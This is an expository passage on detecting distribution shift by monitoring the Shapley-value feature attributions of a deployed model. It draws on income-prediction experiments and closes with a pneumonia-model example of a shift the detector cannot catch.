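Monitoring only the predictions would not reveal the shift, because their distribution is exactly the same as before. But the attributions to the two features now overlap with the old ones only at the end points. Shapley values add up to the prediction minus a fixed baseline, so the predictions cannot change without at least some attributions changing too.

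The detector would raise an alarm here even though the model is still right, because the target in the example is still the sum of the two features. An alarm therefore means that the model is reaching its outputs differently, and someone has to check whether that does any harm.

Monitoring attributions also has an advantage over monitoring the inputs directly. A change in a feature that the model ignores triggers no alarm, because the feature's standard Shapley value stays at zero. Conditional Shapley values can give credit to ignored features, so they don't reliably avoid these alarms.

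In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) tested the detector more widely. In one experiment, a model predicted incomes in the United States, and the new data contained a growing share of an ethnic group missing from the training data. The detector's signal had a correlation of 0.98 with that share, compared with 0.99 for a standard statistical test on the inputs, so attributions were not needed to detect the new group.

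Post-hoc explanations can help locate a distribution shift. Mougan Navarro trained an income model on Californian data from 2014 and applied it to every state and Puerto Rico in 2018. California had changed least and Puerto Rico differed most, mainly in how much place of birth contributed to the model's predictions. Place of birth had also shifted strongly in the income data that Machlanski and colleagues examined. An analyst could use this result to decide which feature to investigate first.

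Detectors of this kind cannot pick up a change in only the relation between the inputs and the target, as Mougan Navarro acknowledges. If a hospital used the pneumonia model to send patients with asthma home, the same kinds of patients would keep arriving. The model would predict the same low risks for those with asthma, with the same attributions to asthma, and the detector's AUC would stay at 0.5 while more patients with asthma died. To discover the change, the hospital would have to compare the predictions with its records of deaths.
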